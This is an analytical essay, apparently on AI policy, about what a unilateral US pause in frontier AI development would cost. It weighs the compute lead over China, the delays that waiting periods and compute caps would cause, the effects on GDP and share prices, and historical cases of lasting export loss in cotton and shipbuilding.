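Parrack argues that America's main advantage is compute, which counting months of research leaves out. He puts the research lead at only a few months but the compute lead at several years, and argues that a country that keeps its compute can regain the lost months. Other estimates of the compute ratio fall on either side of his 9 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put it at 10 to 1 and growing. Export controls on chips account for part of the gap.

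Some of this compute runs AI for customers, and for that use the national ratio matters. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The rest of the compute goes into research, where the ratio between individual laboratories matters. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

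Speed rises more slowly than compute because research can only partly be split into parallel tasks. If speed is proportional to compute to the power a, then 3.5^a = 1.9 and a ≈ 0.51, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. With equal labour, 3.5 times the compute would give 1.76 times the speed, which is close to Parrack's figure. The advantage would be larger if the extra compute also supplied more AI researchers.

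An American laboratory could match its rival's pace with about 29% (1/3.5) of its own compute, which is as much as the rival has. This share does not depend on the square-root rule, since two equally capable laboratories with the same compute should move at the same speed whatever the exponent. The rule does matter for smaller cuts. Under the rule, an American laboratory using 57% of its compute, twice what the rival has, would still work about 1.4 times as fast as the rival. It could use the other 43% for safety and security or for serving customers.

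The rule also applies to a full stop. If the laboratory halted research for three months and then resumed at 1.9 times the rival's speed, it would make up the lost ground in about 3.3 months, because it would gain 0.9 months on the rival every month. Setbacks such as forced pauses have also delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace might prevent enough of them to avoid any net loss of speed.

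The past three years fit this argument badly. If American laboratories had been moving 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones along the same path, the Chinese lag would have grown by nearly six months a year. CAISI did think in May that the gap was widening, but most estimates of the lag for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are below Epoch's seven-month average. The compute advantage may have been smaller in earlier years, and AI has only recently begun to do much of the research. If these don't explain the mismatch, something else must be helping Chinese laboratories keep up with less compute.

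### How the compute advantage could fail

If China pooled its compute and American companies did not, the comparison between single laboratories would no longer apply. An American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, so four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have more. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its national compute into research, each American laboratory could match that with a small fraction of its own compute, and the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else.

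The figure of 17 holds if only one American laboratory does the matching. If China's total compute is 1 and America's is 9, matching takes 0.5, which leaves America with 8.5 against China's 0.5. If three laboratories match separately, the ratio falls to 15. The "small fraction" is harder to reconcile with the ratio of 3.5. Half of China's compute must be at least 29% of what a leading American laboratory has, unless one Chinese laboratory already controls more than half of China's total. Pooling would therefore leave much less room for a slowdown than the ratio of 9 to 1 suggests, unless American companies could pool as well.

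Export controls might also fail. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies catch up because the United States leaves such loopholes open. If the American laboratory had 2 times its rival's compute instead of 3.5 times, its speed advantage would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.4, and it would need half of its compute, instead of 29%, to match the rival.

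China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has built the most advanced chipmaking machines. It also warns that China could do better if export controls are poorly enforced. A limit on American research would not by itself weaken the controls, so this risk exists with or without a pause, but a country that had used up its lead in months would have less protection if the controls then failed.

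The United States might also lose its lead by accident, if it misjudged the lead's size. Parrack suggests spending twice as much on research as China, which leaves a margin for error because the American laboratory would still be pulling away. But setting that level requires knowing how much China spends and how good its unreleased models are. Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or research secrets overnight, and notes that the laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a foreign state. He lists time to improve security as one of the benefits of pacing.

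### How long a delay would the proposed rules cause?

The best available estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used it to test Amodei's proposed waiting period between training an AI system and using it to improve the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Each wait slows progress only a little because research continues with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is still longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new system.

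A cap on research compute has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping research compute at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

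Here are these delays as shares of two estimates of the lead, assuming that the rival's pace does not change:

| Rule | Modelled delay | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 37 days | 40% | 17% |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 135% | 59% |
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year | About 390% | About 170% |

A 60-day wait would thus use up more than half of the lead by Epoch's average and all of it by Raschka's latest count. These shares are only rough guides, because the delays are to superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, which nobody has reached, whereas the leads are between existing models. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months, or 29% of a seven-month lead. The lead could also change before superintelligence arrives. If compute increasingly translates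 into speed, as Parrack expects, then without the wait the United States would reach superintelligence with a lead of more than seven months.

Parrack's rule gives a very different result for the 15% cap. Larsen and Dean's example company would keep 15/64 of its research compute, or about 23%. That is a little below the 29% it needs to match a Chinese rival, so it would work at about nine-tenths of the rival's speed and lose a little over a month of its lead in a year. The year's delay is measured against the same company without a cap, which on Parrack's figures would have been extending its lead. The comparison with the rival assumes that both devote a similar share of their compute to research and have equally capable models.

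A cap and a waiting period would also use up the lead at different times. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap slows development immediately, while the main benefit of a waiting period comes later. A cap would therefore use up some of the lead while China is still clearly behind, whereas a waiting period would do so later, when AI does more of the research and a month of lead may be worth more.

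### Would the rival slow down too?

A country that is behind in AI can learn from the leader's published results, see which products turned out to be possible, distil the leader's models, and steal what it cannot get openly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. They do not measure this effect.

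If the rival's timetable slips by a fraction s of the leader's delay, D, the leader loses only (1 − s) × D of its lead. If s is one half, a 60-day wait uses up 63 days of lead, or 30% of a seven-month lead. If s is 1, the lead stays the same however long the pause lasts.

There are some signs that Chinese laboratories' progress depends on American work. scaling01 found that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. This could be because they train on the outputs of American models (distillation), because following a known path is easier, or because they focus on the skills that the index tests. Anthropic says it has traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories, but nobody outside those laboratories knows how much the copied outputs helped.

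Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers depend on distilling American models. According to She Zongming, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation and three American security agencies intervened. For about two months afterwards, Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models, and some observers concluded that they could not advance without copying. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro then came out 64 days behind the frontier, compared with 95 for Kimi K3, so Chinese open-weight models were closer to the frontier after the defences went up than before. She Zongming takes this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, and cites Moonshot's statement that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's design.

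Moonshot's K3.1 Pro suggests that a laboratory can keep advancing when distillation becomes harder. Moonshot may still have relied partly on distillation, since it could have collected American models' outputs before the defences tightened or got around the defences afterwards. It could also still learn from everything the Americans published. American companies were releasing strong new models throughout those months, so the episode shows little about what would happen if they stopped.

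A short pause may slow the rival less than a long one. A follower seven months behind still has seven months of demonstrated advances to copy, even if the leader releases nothing new. Running out of advances to copy would slow the follower most as it caught up, which is when the leader most needs it to slow down. The follower's dependence on the leader therefore protects the leader better against being overtaken than against losing its lead.

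Researchers could measure this dependence more directly. The test proposed in *America First* would require access to foreign training data or a reliable way to detect copied outputs. A laboratory could also train two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score. The difference would measure the effect of distillation, but not of published research or theft.

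Another test is whether Chinese laboratories take much longer to match models that American companies withheld than models they could query. If they do, access to the leader's models helps them catch up. Kimi K3's weak results in hacking fit that pattern, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and some of the American models that did better were already public. A stronger test would compare many skills and record when each American model first became available to outsiders and how long Chinese developers took to match it.

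## How much growth and investment would be lost at home?

A country that paused could lose in three ways at home, whatever its rivals did. Companies would spend less on data centres and chips, better models would reach firms and workers later, and the shares of AI companies would fall. People often add these losses together, but this counts part of the damage more than once, because share prices are estimates of future profits, and AI companies will mostly earn those profits by making their customers more productive. Data-centre spending is a cost of that productivity. If a data centre is cancelled, the country loses the later benefits but keeps the steel, electricity and labour for other uses.

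### How much growth comes from building data centres?

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. A little over half of that, 1.3% of GDP, is above the 2015 to 2022 trend. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4%, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

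A common claim is that AI investment accounts for about half of American growth. *How the U.S. economy became hooked on AI spending* (Putzier, 2025) reported that the share in the first six months of 2025 might be as high as half. Bloomberg Economics put the net contribution for the same period at around one percentage point, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Other estimates of the contribution range from none of the growth to nearly all of it. Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software had supplied 92% of growth in the same half-year, but added that the economy would probably still have grown without the boom, because interest rates would have been lower (both reported in Hill (2025), *Data center investment drives US economy growth*). *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, credits AI with about 1.3 percentage points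 of the economy's roughly 2% growth over three quarters. Goldman Sachs economists argued that imports had cancelled out the whole contribution in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes that and puts the contribution at 0.4 points.

Much of the disagreement is about imports. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), adds up the growth that came from software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for net imports of computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), which gives the note's results, AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 before the adjustment and 0.14 after it. In the next quarter it contributed 0.73 points after the adjustment, about a third of that quarter's growth.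 Because the adjusted figure rose fivefold in one quarter, a share based on a few months of data is a poor guide to what a pause would cost.

### Why would output fall by less than spending?

GDP measures what a country produces. When an American company buys a $10,000 server from abroad, statisticians add $10,000 to investment and subtract $10,000 for the import. If the company cancels the order, investment falls but American production stays the same, and the foreign supplier loses the sale. Furman assumes 75% of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports. The import share is close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction.

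Suppose that AI investment is 2% of GDP, that half of that is spent on imports, and that a pause cuts AI investment by half. Investment then falls by 1% of GDP and imports fall by 0.5%, so demand for the country's own output falls by 0.5% of GDP. For the United States, whose GDP is about $34 trillion, that would be roughly $170 billion in the first year. With Furman's import share of 75%, the fall would be 0.25% of GDP, or about $85 billion. Any lost foreign sales of AI services would add to this.

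These figures cover the first year and assume that none of the idle workers and equipment find other uses. If a third of them did within the year, the loss of 0.5% would shrink to about 0.33%. If investment fell once and then stayed at its new level, it would reduce growth only in the first year, but output would remain lower until the idle workers and equipment found other uses.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, criticises commentators who subtract data centres from GDP growth and treat the remainder as what would have happened without them. This calculation ignores how the rest of the economy would have adjusted. Builders and lenders would have turned to other projects, and the central bank would have set a different interest rate. The American economy was already close to full employment with inflation above target, so the Federal Reserve had reason to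 keep interest rates higher to make room for the data centres. Higher rates discouraged other investment, such as housing.

AI seems to have displaced other investment. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22%, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. According to Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row to early 2026. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* found that data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. Some of the other investment would have fallen anyway, so these figures show how much room there might be for a recovery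 if AI development paused, but not whether one would happen.

Furman estimates the net effect with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's model of the American economy. In the simulation, the data-centre boom alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. With the rise in share prices included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. If both booms ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, far short of a recession. These estimates exclude any productivity gains from AI.

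The consultancy Capital Economics reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimated that an AI pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth and would probably hurt Taiwan and Korea more, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*. His colleague Stephen Brown expected current projects to continue for a while because construction takes so long. The firm also forecasts that, even without a pause, AI investment will grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. If that forecast is right, a pause in 2028 would cause only part of that year's decline.

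Both analyses describe a boom that ends because investors lose interest, and a government-ordered pause could end it more abruptly. Brown's argument depends on demand for AI services staying strong. A ban on use would remove that demand at once, while a limit on training would leave it in place but free up a lot of chips. If Larsen and Dean's example company stopped all its research on more capable models and used those chips for customers instead, it could serve more than four times as much demand. Even if demand doubled every year, the company could go about two years without buying another chip, so orders might fall by much more than half. In the worked example, a complete halt to AI investment would lower demand for domestic output by 1% of GDP instead of 0.5%.

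FRB/US also treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. In a real bust, lenders may lose money on half-finished data centres and then refuse to lend to sound businesses. Putzier warned in 2025 that growth had become so dependent on AI that a bust could cause a wider downturn. Furman's simulation suggests this is unlikely if the adjustment is orderly, but it is of little use for judging the effects of a panic.

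### How much would productivity suffer?

A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that AI's effect on American productivity growth appeared small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. In experiments, workers often do particular tasks faster with AI, but Soto and colleagues found that these gains were not adding up across the economy. Productivity often rises only years after investment in a new technology, so estimates of what a pause would cost depend mainly on forecasts.

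Two well-known forecasts from 2024, one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the other by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten. Both estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output from a given amount of labour and capital, by multiplying four numbers: the share of tasks that AI could affect, the share of those where using it would be profitable, the average cost saving, and labour's share of the value produced. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs beside those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute with three scenarios for 2030.

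| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks AI can affect** | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Share of those done with AI** | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Saving per task** | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| **Labour's share** | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Total gain** | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
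| **Points a year** | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

*Korinek and colleagues measure the saving in logarithms. A value of 0.45 means that a task becomes about 57% more productive.

The gap between the two 2024 forecasts comes from four inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel's values are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as high as Acemoglu's, which multiply to a roughly tenfold difference. AI has improved a great deal since 2024, so Acemoglu's assumption that it can affect only a fifth of tasks now looks low. But it is still uncertain how many tasks people will hand over to AI and how much they will save by doing so.

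GDP rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also invest more when the return on capital rises. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI and growing by 2.4% a year instead of 2%. In the substantial scenario it is 8.3% higher and growing by 5.4%, and in the extreme scenario it is 32.4% higher and growing by 15.4%. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. When they asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected of AI, the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario.

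Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think the extreme case very unlikely within 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep exploding. They consider 4–5% annual growth a much more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a huge change, they point out, because an economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. They argue that for growth to exceed 10%, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on what it produces, and there would have to be enough buyers and investment. The economy would also have to avoid AI-driven cyberattacks that destroyed economic value, and automated research would have to bring an explosion in new technology. A pause might make such attacks easier to avoid if it gave companies time to improve security, but it would delay the explosion in new technology.

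### A simple rule for the lost output

A rough estimate of the productivity loss needs three numbers:

lost GDP level = AI's yearly contribution to growth × the share that needs new frontier models × the length of the pause

If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth and half of that depends on new frontier models, a one-year pause leaves GDP 0.5% lower at the end of the year. The loss in the spending example is the same percentage, but it fades as workers and equipment find other uses, while this one lasts until the country catches up. Under the same assumption that half of AI's contribution depends on new models, a one-year pause at the growth rates Korinek and colleagues give for 2030 would lower GDP by 0.2% in their modest scenario, 1.7% in the substantial one and 6.7% in the extreme one. A pause in 2027 would lower GDP by less at first, because almost all the divergence between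 their scenarios comes after that year.

Their inputs also give some idea of the middle number, the share that needs new frontier models. They estimate that AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. If a pause until 2030 kept the share of tasks affected at 14% but use within those tasks spread as forecast, the productivity gain in 2030 would be 30% smaller in the modest scenario, 53% in the substantial one and 72% in the extreme one. One half is therefore a reasonable middle value, though the share is larger if AI would otherwise have improved faster.

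These percentages may be too high, because the 14% is based on what people were using Anthropic's Claude for in late 2025, and existing models can do more than that. A country that paused alone could also use foreign models. If Chinese open-weight models overtook the American ones, American firms could download them, though few use such models now. The productivity loss would then be smaller, even though American developers had lost their lead. A ban on using AI would increase the share lost, because firms would lose the gains from existing models too.

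The length used in the rule should be how long the pause delays better models. If the whole American industry had copied Anthropic's six-week training delay, and useful capabilities had arrived three days later as a result (the upper end of Lifland's estimate for dangerous capabilities), the rule would give a loss of about 0.004% of GDP, or a little over $1 billion.

A country could make up lost ground after the pause, because researchers may have saved up ideas and companies may have more chips than before, so progress could be faster than usual for a while. If output fell 0.5% below the path it would have followed without a pause over one year, then steadily returned to that path over the next two, the total loss would be 0.75% of one year's GDP. If progress only returned to its old speed, output would stay about 0.5% below that path. Even that gap would eventually close if AI ran out of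 new tasks to take over, because the delayed country would reach the same limit later.

The loss grows if the pause postpones a period of accelerating growth. If a pause in 2027 delayed every later gain from AI by a year, GDP at the start of 2030 would be about 0.4% lower than otherwise in the modest scenario and more than 12% lower in the extreme one. The rule would leave out most of the loss in the extreme scenario because it uses the growth rate at the time of the pause.

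The loss would also compound if less research now meant permanently slower growth. A reduction of only 0.1 percentage points a year would leave GDP about 3% lower after 30 years. In Korinek and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra research raises the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate, and even in the extreme scenario that stock is only 0.61% larger by 2030. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out important ways automated research could speed up further automation. The cost of a long pause therefore depends heavily on whether AI's improvement of its own successors leads to lasting acceleration in the wider economy.

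GDP is also an incomplete measure of what people would lose. For instance, it would barely reflect the value of a cure that arrived a year late. It doesn't show who bears the loss, either. In the extreme scenario, AI raises total income from work by only 0.5% but income from capital by 81%, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. Owners of capital would therefore bear nearly all the lost income from a pause in that scenario, unless the government had planned to tax their gains and share them out.

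### How far would share prices fall?

In May 2026 an investor published a model of what a two-year pause would do to the American stock market. In the median result, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, would immediately fall 27.8%, a loss of $20 trillion. A year later it would still be 17.6% lower. Frontier laboratories would lose 69% of their value at first and chip companies 56%. Companies outside AI would lose 12% but recover almost all of it within a year.

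The model is of an international pause in which a world agency enforces drastic limits from the start of 2028. Progress in AI capabilities slows by a factor of five, and spending on training falls by 90%. When the pause ends, regulation keeps progress at half its unrestricted speed. The investor also assumes that, without a pause, market participants in 2028 would expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040, far above what Moll and Imas consider reasonable. If market participants expected less growth, the pause would cause smaller losses.

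The immediate fall ranges from 18.9% to 35.9%, depending on assumptions about how central AI is to growth and how much of its value needs new training runs. The length of the pause matters much less, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. Most of the missing revenue comes long after the pause has ended. In 2040 the AI industry earns $26 trillion in the model, compared with $201 trillion without a pause. One intermediate result is a loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than eleven times the model's value for the whole index, so some other step must scale it down. The 27.8% figure is better read as a sign of a large fall than as a precise forecast.

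The result could be better or worse if the United States paused alone. American laboratories would lose time, and customers to foreign rivals, so their shares might fall further. Chip companies could sell more abroad, as far as export controls allowed. Companies that only use AI would benefit from continued progress elsewhere. Investors might also expect a unilateral pause to end sooner, although in this model that would make little difference.

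Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over decades, so a fall of $20 trillion, more than half of a year's American GDP, would not mean that the country produced that much less. Prices can fall because investors become more nervous, even if expected profits stay the same. They also fall when shareholders lose income that somebody else gains. For example, if laboratories cut their prices because a pause left them with spare chips, their profits would shrink and their customers would save money.

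Falling share prices reduce output when people who feel poorer spend less. If Americans owned all the shares and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $600 billion, or about 1.8% of GDP. The effect on output would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and some of the lost spending would have gone on imports, but it could still be larger than the 0.5% in the data-centre example. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* likewise describes the stock boom's effect on consumption as even more important than how much AI investment goes on imports. The Federal Reserve could reduce the damage by keeping interest rates lower than it otherwise would, and Furman's simulation of a reversal assumes that it does.

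## Could a temporary pause cause a lasting loss of exports?

A country that paused would probably lose some foreign sales while its rivals brought out better products. If the customers came back afterwards, the loss would be brief. Economists have studied when temporary setbacks in other industries become permanent, but they disagree about how much losing an export industry hurts a country.

### When does losing exports make a country poorer?

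In 1994 the economist Paul Krugman called competitiveness "a dangerous obsession" and argued that countries do not compete as firms do. Pepsi's success usually hurts Coca-Cola, but when China does well, it also becomes a bigger customer for American goods and a supplier of better or cheaper ones. Exports were then only about a tenth of American output, so American living standards depended mostly on how productive Americans were at home. On this view, losing AI exports would cost a country much less than the lost sales, because engineers and investors would move to other industries. The country would lose only the difference between what they earned in AI and what they earned next.

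Ralph Gomory and William Baumol argued in a 2000 book that trading partners' interests can conflict. They said a rich country gains when a poor one starts to develop, but can lose when the poor one becomes good enough to take over the rich country's most productive industries. Paul Samuelson reached a similar conclusion in 2004.

Suppose, for example, that American workers could make either 200 units of software or 50 machines, and Chinese workers could make either 50 units of software or 200 machines. If each country specialises and they swap half of what they make, each ends up with 100 units of software and 100 machines. Now suppose China becomes 16 times as productive at software, so it could make 800 units. Either country must then give up four units of software to make one machine, so neither gains from trade. If Americans divide their workers equally between the two industries, they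 have 100 units of software and 25 machines, which is 75 fewer machines than before, although they are just as productive. If China improved further, its software would become cheap enough for Americans to import, and they would start to gain from trade again.

In Krugman's own 1986 model of technology gaps, a leading country can also lose when a follower catches up. He accepted this possibility in 1994 but calculated that changes in the prices of exports and imports had barely affected American incomes, so the dispute is mostly about how large the loss is.

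### How could a short stop move an industry for good?

A temporary setback can cause a lasting loss of exports in an industry that improves with practice. *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences* (Krugman, 1987) models this using learning by doing, the fall in cost or rise in quality that comes from production experience. In the model, two countries can each make many goods, and customers buy each good from the country that makes it more cheaply. Making a good gives a country experience that lowers its costs further, so the country that makes a good today tends to keep making it. But if an interruption lasts long enough for the other country to become the cheaper producer, production moves to that country and stays there.

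In symbols, a country's productivity is K^ε, where K is its experience and ε is the learning elasticity. K is everything the country has produced so far, plus the spillover, which is the fraction δ of the other country's production experience that benefits it. At an elasticity of 0.3, each doubling of experience cuts costs by about 19%.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of experience, and the follower has 80 and adds 16 a year. The leader then stops for two years. The result depends on how much of the follower's new experience spills over:

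| Spillover | Leader's experience | Follower's experience | Productivity edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 112 | Follower, by 3.5% |
| One third | 110.7 | 112 | Follower, by 0.4% |
| One half | 116 | 112 | Leader, by 1.1% |

If none of the follower's new experience spills over to the leader, the follower is 1.12^0.3 ≈ 1.035 times as productive as the leader when the two-year pause ends. If their other costs are the same, customers now buy from the follower and the leader has no reason to restart. After two more years, the follower is 11.6% more productive. Early on, the leader could win the industry back with a subsidy or wage cut of about 3.5%, but the amount needed rises every year. If more than 37.5% of the follower's new experience spills over, the leader is still ahead when the pause ends.

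A rival could also use subsidies to take advantage of a pause. In Krugman's model, a country can capture industries a few at a time by subsidising each one until its firms have enough experience to compete unaided. A pause by the leader would reduce the subsidy needed. China already subsidises AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that three Chinese regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half.

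The best evidence on spillovers comes from chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly data on the makers of seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of a factory's output could be defective, and experience could bring this below 10%. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20%, close to the figure in the example. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one, which corresponds to the one-third spillover in the table. Knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country.

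Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips usually did little to help a firm make the next, so a firm that missed a generation could start the next one at little disadvantage. If AI works the same way, a country that sat out one generation of models could compete again in the next. But more recently, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found that factories do carry experience from one technology to another, and estimated a learning rate of about 22% from data for 2004 to 2019. They also found large spillovers across borders, but warned that these depend on firms choosing to share what they know. A rival that overtook the leader might stop sharing.

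The worked example is stricter than most proposed pauses, because the leader stops completely. Under a limit on training, companies would still learn from serving customers. If the leader kept adding 8 units a year, half the follower's rate, it would finish with 116 units even without spillover. The example is too favorable to the leader in another respect, because the follower needs 15 months to catch up, whereas the American lead over China is probably well under a year. The elasticity is also uncertain, because it comes from factory data, and AI models may improve more through research than through the experience of selling them.

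### Why might a rival stay after the pause?

Even without any learning, customers might be slow to return because entering a new market has a fixed cost. A foreign company has to spend money on finding distributors, building a reputation and hiring local staff, and it cannot recover that money if it leaves. *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar* (Krugman, 1988) summarises a model of this, developed with Richard Baldwin, in which a large or long disturbance can have lasting effects but a small one does not.

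Suppose a Chinese AI company would have to spend $100 million to enter the Brazilian market and wants the money back within five years. It would normally earn only $10 million a year there, so it stays out. If an American pause raised that to $60 million a year for two years, the company would earn $150 million over five years, so it would enter. When the pause ended, it would stay, because it would have already paid to enter and would still earn $10 million a year. With a six-month pause, it would earn only $75 million over five years, so it would stay out. A pause just long enough to attract new competitors could therefore do much more lasting damage than a slightly shorter one.

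Krugman looked for this effect after the American dollar rose sharply in the early 1980s, which made American goods expensive for years. From 1981 to 1986 the dollar averaged 31% above the level that would have kept the country's net investment position abroad stable. He predicted exports and imports from incomes, prices and productivity, and found that trade had not shifted against the United States after mid-1984. Exports were slightly higher than expected from the earlier pattern. Krugman blamed the country's continuing trade problems on a long decline in its productivity advantage over other countries.

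This is encouraging for a country considering a pause, though the data ended in 1986, when the dollar had only recently fallen. The data also covered total exports, so gains in some industries could have hidden permanent losses in others. And a pause on AI development would stop companies from improving their products, which the expensive dollar did not do to American companies.

### What happened in cotton and shipbuilding?

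The clearest test of whether a temporary interruption can move an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. Britain mechanised cotton spinning much faster than France in the 1780s and 1790s, and by one estimate had 18,000 spinning jennies in 1790 when France had 900. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from continental Europe. Smugglers still brought them in, but by longer routes that raised costs much more in northern France than in the south.

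In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) used this difference as a natural experiment. She compared changes in spinning capacity between regions where the cost of trading with Britain rose a lot and regions where it rose little. The better-protected regions expanded more and still had more mechanised spinning long after the wars. In an earlier draft, Juhász (2015) estimated that each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about 3 extra spindles in 1840 and 5 or 6 in 1887. The protected regions also had higher industrial output per person, but this advantage disappeared later in the nineteenth century.

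A country that paused AI development alone would be in Britain's position, and its rival in France's. The French cotton industry gained from the blockade for most of a century, yet Britain continued to dominate the world cotton trade, so a follower can make lasting gains without displacing the leader. But British mills kept spinning and improving throughout the blockade, which makes the case more like a ban on selling AI abroad than a halt to development. It is also uncertain how competitive the French spinners became, because France kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, although French cotton exports did grow.

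Technology also spreads more easily now. Britain banned exports of spinning machinery and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, which made it hard for French firms to learn from British ones. In *Testing the infant-industry argument*, Smith (2018) reports Juhász's warning that companies today can move technology and people around the world much more easily. Juhász added that temporary protection only really helps countries behind the technological frontier. A follower might therefore benefit from the leader's pause, but the leader could not expect to rebuild its position just by shutting out foreign competitors afterwards.

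Shipbuilding shows that a lead can outlast its original cause. In the mid-nineteenth century, North America led the world in building wooden ships. The industry then moved to Britain as shipbuilders switched to metal, which was cheaper there. Britain's cost advantage had largely disappeared by 1890, but Hanlon (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, found that Britain remained dominant through 1911, the last year studied. To isolate the effect of British competition, Hanlon (2017) compared yards on the Atlantic coast, which faced it, with yards on the Great Lakes, which were largely shielded from it. The Atlantic yards struggled to switch to metal.

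Hanlon attributes Britain's lasting lead to its large pools of skilled shipbuilders. Using census records, Hanlon (2018) found in *Skilled Immigrants and American Industrialization* that Newport News in Virginia, one of the American yards that did catch up, relied at first on skilled immigrants, mainly from Britain. If AI is similar, a country that paused could keep much of its advantage as long as its researchers stayed, but if a rival built up a larger pool of researchers, dislodging it might take decades.

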